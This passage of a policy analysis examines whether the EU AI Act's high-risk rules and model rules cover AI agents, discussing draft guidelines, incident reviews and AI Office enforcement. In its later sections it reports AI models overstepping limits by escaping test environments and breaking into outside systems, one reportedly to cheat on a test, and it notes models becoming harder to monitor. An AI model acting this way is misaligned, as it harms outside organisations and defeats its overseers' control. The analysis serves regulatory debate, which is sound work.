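ACT's response never mentions agents, so it takes no position on agent-specific measures. Its requests would still matter to a small company that builds a scheduling agent on another developer's model, since the same model could also rank job applicants. But a company that wants clearer duties might also welcome guidance on agents.

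### What delay and unclear rules cost

Postponing the high-risk rules leaves a gap in protection. The Commission told member states in December 2025 that no AI system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Until December 2027, an employer can therefore use an agent to reject job applicants without the Act requiring human oversight or logs. The delay also affects provisions that the legislators did not formally postpone, such as Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. That right has no practical effect while no system is high-risk. The Act's bans and transparency rules still apply to the employer's agent, as does data protection law.

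The Commission wanted to start the high-risk rules once standards or other support were ready, with a final deadline in case they were not. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the legislators chose fixed dates instead. Companies therefore know their deadline but may have to meet it without standards that cover agents. The Commission answers that standards are voluntary and that its guidelines can bridge the gap.

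Unclear rules are costly for companies too. Busch warns that legal uncertainty could lead some providers to keep shopping agents out of the EU and others to launch them anyway, leaving consumers with less protection. Busch is discussing consumer law and has not measured these effects, but unclear classification under the AI Act could have similar results. A provider that cannot tell whether its agent is high-risk must pay for legal advice, comply with rules that may not apply, or risk a fine.

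Companies seem to want this clarity. Maiziere, writing for the British trade association techUK, says that many people had repeatedly asked how the Act applies to agents. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the Omnibus, reports that stakeholders often wanted clearer rules more than different ones. The burden argument is therefore a reason to publish guidance on agents as well as to avoid new duties.

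### What the Commission is doing without new rules

The same staff document lists planned guidelines on substantial modification, responsibilities along the supply chain, and monitoring after sale, all areas where agents raise difficult questions. The guidelines will apply to AI generally, but the Commission could answer many of those questions by including examples involving agents.

The AI Office is also monitoring agents and says it will consider strategies for their risks "if need be". Its call for tenders on technical help with AI safety includes a separate contract for evaluating the safety and security of agents. This work could give standards bodies some of the tests they lack.

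On 16 November 2026, the AI Office presented possible work streams to the AI Act Advisory Forum, a body that advises the Commission and the member states' AI Board. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, members split into groups to discuss either AI agents or AI companions, then reported their conclusions to the full meeting. The Commission did not include those conclusions in its account or say whether agents would become a work stream.

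## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

Most people on both sides accept that the Act covers agents. They disagree about whether a list of purposes can cover a product with no fixed purpose, and about whether agents have done enough harm to justify a new listing. In 2026, AI models being tested broke into other companies' systems, which raised the question of whether Annex III is the right place to deal with such risks.

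### Does classification by purpose catch general-purpose agents?

The most detailed answer so far is in the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which the European Commission released for consultation on 19 May. Under paragraph 12, a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. The Commission treats uses that the provider has not ruled out as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable.

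Suppose a provider sells an agent that can read email, edit documents and operate a company's other software, and offers it for all office work without limits. Sorting job applications is office work, so under paragraph 12 the agent is high-risk before any customer has used it for hiring. The filter would not exempt it, because ranking applicants almost certainly involves profiling them. Having a person approve each ranking would not exempt it either. According to the European Commission, human involvement does not affect whether a use falls within Annex III, although it can help to show that a task is only preparatory. Classification by purpose is therefore harder to evade by adding an approval step than a definition based on autonomy would be.

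Paragraph 12 may go further than the Act, which defines the intended purpose by what the provider specifies, not by what the provider fails to rule out. A provider could argue that the Commission has blurred the Act's distinction between intended use and foreseeable misuse. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the point authoritatively.

Many providers would probably respond by excluding hiring. Suppose the office agent's provider does so in its instructions, contracts and advertising, and an employer uses the agent to rank applicants anyway. Article 25(1) then makes the employer the provider, so it would have to document, test for accuracy and assess the conformity of an agent it did not build. It might also get no technical help, because the original provider, having clearly excluded hiring, has no duty to cooperate. The Act covers this use but places the duties on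 the company less able to carry them out. A sensible employer that knew about the rule would buy a proper recruitment product instead.

It is also unclear what counts as changing the purpose. A company that builds a recruitment tool on top of the agent has clearly changed it. A manager who asks the agent, as a one-off, to pick the best five of forty CVs may only have misused it. An agent told to fill a vacant shift could even start comparing candidates without being asked to. A simple CV-scoring program cannot take on a new task like this, so the critics have found a problem specific to agents. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that could address it.

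Suppose a provider sells a chain of AI agents for recruitment, in which one extracts information from CVs, another scores the candidates and a third writes the rejection letters. Paragraph 75 treats linked systems as one if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, and it expressly includes agentic systems. The chain is therefore high-risk, even if the extraction agent could have used the filter on its own.

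Paragraph 76 keeps genuinely separable parts out of the high-risk category. An agent that books meeting rooms after the employer has chosen whom to interview would be exempt, but one that prepares the data for scoring would not. The case is harder when an employer buys the three agents from different companies and connects them itself. The Commission would treat the combination as one system, but these paragraphs do not explain who the provider would be. The employer is the obvious candidate because it gave the combination its purpose, but it may know little about how each agent works.

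A shopping agent that spends a consumer's money is easier to classify, because paragraph 77 confirms that a system without a listed purpose cannot be high-risk under Annex III. The agent would probably still not be high-risk if it applied for store credit on the consumer's behalf, because the relevant listing covers systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness, which is the lender's job. People who think the existing rules suffice would leave such an agent to consumer law, despite its gaps.

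The draft may still change. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July, and said it would adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have adopted them by early December. Industry has pushed back on paragraph 12, the paragraph that matters most for general-purpose agents. ACT, a developers' association, has asked the Commission to classify systems by their stated purpose. If the Commission accepted that request in full, an agent sold without limits on its use could escape the high-risk rules because its provider had never mentioned hiring.

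### Have agents done the kind of harm that justifies a listing?

In its first annual review, published on 20 May 2026, the Commission applied the Article 7 test of comparable risk and proposed no change to Annex III. Many member states saw no need for a change, and seven confirmed this in writing. They generally considered it too early to change a list that nobody had yet applied.

The European Commission also examined 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, taken from a database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Almost half fell outside the Act or were sufficiently covered by other EU laws. Another 10% or so mostly involved medical devices and self-driving vehicles, which the Act handles through its rules on regulated products. The Commission looked more closely at about 30%, but two thirds of those concerned practices that the Act bans or might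 need to ban. That left roughly 380 relevant to Annex III.

Existing listings probably covered a large share of these incidents, such as those involving software that scans CVs. Many of the others involved political disinformation, which falls under democratic processes but does not clearly match a listed use. The Commission said it would consider this in its guidelines. The clearest gap the Commission found was in the list of banned practices, and the Digital Omnibus has since closed it by banning AI for sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. That ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline.

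The review never discusses agents. This is weak evidence that agents have caused little harm, though defenders of the present rules could cite it. The database relies mostly on press coverage, and an agent that quietly mishandles benefit claims is less likely to make the news than a deepfake of a politician. The database's summaries were also often too short for the Commission to classify an incident.

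The data also ended on 31 May 2025, before the failures people now cite most often, such as the losses of Anthropic's shop agent at the *Wall Street Journal* in late 2025. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, in May 2026. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board.

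These failures show that agents can behave in ways their developers did not intend, but they would not justify a listing under Article 7. The newspaper lost money in an experiment it had agreed to host, which is not harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The other two incidents are more serious because they affected outsiders, but neither agent was intended for use in any of the eight areas. Including them in the review would probably not have changed its conclusion about Annex III.

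Better candidates for a listing may come from less dramatic uses that the Commission is already monitoring. Some respondents to its public consultation wanted it to list AI for debt collection, which energy, telecoms and financial companies increasingly use. Such a listing would cover an agent that contacts debtors and negotiates repayments, which could seriously harm someone who agreed to payments they could not afford. Others wanted the critical infrastructure listing to cover more than safety components. That could bring in an agent that maintains a power company's systems, whose mistakes might cut off supply. Both listings would describe a use, so they would also cover systems that are not agents. The Commission wants more evidence on how widely companies use such systems and what harm they cause.

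That evidence will be slow to arrive. The Commission expects to learn more once national authorities enforce the high-risk rules. Until those rules apply, the Act's duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems has no practical effect. The next review will probably have to rely on press reports again, unless the Commission finds another source.

The Commission must carry out that review in 2026 and publish its findings. No second report appears to have come out by early December. The first came out ten months after the consultation ended, and a similar delay would leave the data out of date again. Outdated data matters more for agents than for most AI, because companies are adopting agents quickly and giving them more to do.

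### Is Annex III the right layer?

The most alarming incidents of 2026 happened while developers were testing their models. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did so to cheat on the test. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

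No Annex III listing would have applied to these tests, even if the high-risk rules had been in force. A provider must comply with those rules when it places a system on the market or puts it into service, and Article 2(8) generally excludes research and testing before that point. The models also had none of the purposes listed in Annex III. The entry for critical infrastructure, for example, covers AI meant to serve as a safety component, not AI that breaks into someone else's systems. Adding agents to Annex III would not have brought the tests under the high-risk rules, because the tests would still have taken place before any sale.

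In the annual review, one member state suggested banning AI intended to develop or distribute malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission thought other EU laws probably covered the risk but agreed to monitor it. Even the proposed ban would not have covered these incidents unless the developers had intended their models to cause such harm.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models are more relevant because they address what a model can do, not only the use for which a company sells it. Providers of models with systemic risk must manage their models' risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate models and require providers to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Providers can be fined up to 3% of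 worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or giving misleading answers. The Commission will usually hold a structured dialogue with a provider before ordering measures.

When a journalist asked in September about a proposal to slow AI development, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. A few days earlier, another spokesperson had said the Act was "fully enforced". That was an overstatement, because the high-risk rules do not yet apply.

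The AI Office first used its new powers in late August, when it requested information from more than 30 model providers. Some questions concerned safety and security, and others copyright and transparency. Cornelißen notes that the Commission did not say at the time whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received formal requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that they had by October. The AI Office had found the documents that the two companies supplied voluntarily insufficient.

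Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission later asked both companies for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The questions are useful, but they do not yet show that the AI Office can prevent another incident. The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine, restriction or recall by early December.

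The main legal doubt is whether these powers cover a model still in testing. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the AI Office therefore has no power over the test incidents. Soares quotes the Commission's opposing view that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there is no clear consensus.

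The two positions are easier to reconcile for a model that its developer eventually sells, because the AI Office could then examine how the developer assessed and contained the model's risks from the beginning. It would have a weaker case against a model that never reaches the EU market, and a recall would achieve little if nobody in the EU could use the model. The facts may also differ between incidents. Stan describes one of the OpenAI models as the company's flagship, and if that model was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI would find it harder to invoke the research exemption. OpenAI might respond that the version being tested was a separate model. According to Cornelißen, the Commission would not comment on which versions were available in the EU.

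Enforcement also has practical limits. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on the RubyGems incident. A duty to report does little if the AI Office learns about an attack from outside researchers months later. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a provider can say it has shut down the model and moved on to another. He suggests checking whether companies keep their commitments under the code of practice, and clarifying what the AI Office can demand, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed a safety problem. These measures would help prevent further incidents, whereas a recall deals with a model that has already caused one.

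The AI Office also needs people to do this work. Stan reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers took effect. Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the office has sufficient legal powers but needs more resources, expertise and political support to use them.

Some organisations that want stronger action on agents hold a similar view. In November, The Future Society, whose *Ahead of the Curve* had called for more attention to agents, joined other groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament in an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, they asked the EU to fully enforce the rules for models, with fines and removal from the market if necessary, and to build the capacity to check providers' claims about their models. The summary includes no request to add agents to Annex III.
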